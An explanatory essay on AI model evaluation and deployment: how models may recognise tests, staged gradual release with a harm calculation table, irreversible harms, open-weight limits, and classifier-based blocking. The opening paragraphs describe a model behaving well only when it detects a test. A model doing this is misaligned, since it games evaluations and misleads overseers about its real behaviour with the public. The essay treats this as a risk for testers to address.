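Metal behaves the same way in a test rig as in flight if the loads are the same. But a language model responds to everything in its input, which may include signs that the conversation is a test, such as an unusually tidy question or a file with obviously invented names. If the model has learned to behave better when such signs are present, its test results will overstate how well it behaves with the public.

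Suppose a model misbehaves in one real conversation in 1,000, but recognises nine out of ten tests and always behaves well in those. Testers would measure a failure rate of one in 10,000. In 10,000 tests, they would expect one failure and have a 37% chance of seeing none. If the model recognised no tests, they would expect ten failures and would almost certainly see some. If it recognised every test, no amount of testing would reveal the fault.

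Real messages reduce this problem because they look like real use. They work best when the model only has to write an answer. A model that can also search files or send emails needs a copy of the user's files and mailbox, and gaps in that copy may reveal the test. Testers can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but finding none does not prove that the test had no effect.

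### The case for gradual release

Neither recruited testers nor old conversations fully match the public, so a developer can release a model to a small share of users first, monitor it, and expand access if nothing goes wrong. If the developer selects those users at random, instead of inviting volunteers or careful drivers, they will use the model much as everyone else does at the time. The trial will also include new uses as they appear.

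How much this helps depends on how quickly the developer can respond. Suppose a model receives 2.6 billion messages a day, about as many as ChatGPT did in June 2025. Suppose also that one message in ten million leads to harm and, for simplicity, that every harm leads to a report. The developer needs 20 reports to recognise the problem and then two days to withdraw the model.

| | Release to everyone | Release to 1% of users |
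|---|---|---|
| Harms per day | 260 | 2.6 |
| Time until 20 reports | About 2 hours | Nearly 8 days |
| Harms before recognition | 20 | 20 |
| Harms during the two days of withdrawal | 520 | 5 |
| Total | 540 | 25 |

Gradual release prevents nearly all the harm that would otherwise follow once the developer recognises a problem. It does not reduce the number of people harmed before then, because the developer needs the same evidence either way. The developer could also reduce that number, here 20, by looking for problems instead of waiting for reports.

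The calculation assumes that people notice and report the harm. Someone who receives flattering advice may never do so, and a small release would then produce no reports of the problem. The calculation also assumes that the fault appears soon. If users double the range of tasks they try in their first six months, a one-week trial will miss faults in many of the later tasks. A trial with 1% of users also won't show what happens when everyone makes the same request at once, as Waymo's cars did in the blackout.

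Critics of gradual release can accept all this and still object that some harms cannot be undone. Withdrawing a model does not help a patient with a brain bleed who has already gone to lie down in a dark room on the model's advice. If a model gives someone usable instructions for a serious attack, the developer can close the account but cannot take back the instructions. Even one case of a harm that serious is too many, and 25 is far too many.

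Gradual release may not be possible for a model with open weights, whose developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download. Llama 3, one of the three models in the Oxford trial, is an example. Once people have copies, the developer cannot limit the model to 1% of users or withdraw it.

This objection is convincing for severe, irreversible harms, but it does not justify keeping every imperfect model from the public. Most faults are more like a wrong recipe than an attack, and private tests have repeatedly missed faults that ordinary use exposes within days. Delay also deprives people who would have benefited. The sensible approach is to sort the possible harms before release. Developers can look for recoverable harms with a small, monitored release, but for the others they need strong evidence from tests and safeguards before anyone outside has access.

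Bean and colleagues propose an order for testing AI medical advice that takes this difference into account. Developers would first test models with people acting out written scenarios, who cannot be hurt by a wrong answer, and move to more realistic conditions only after the models succeed.

Anthropic took another route with Fable 5, releasing the model widely but blocking a broad range of cybersecurity requests, intending to refine the classifiers later. This limits harm from the start, but it has the same trade-off as putting new nuclear fuel in a cool part of the core. A blocked request doesn't show what the model would have done, so Anthropic has to get that evidence from its own testers, its partners or government evaluators before it can safely block fewer requests.
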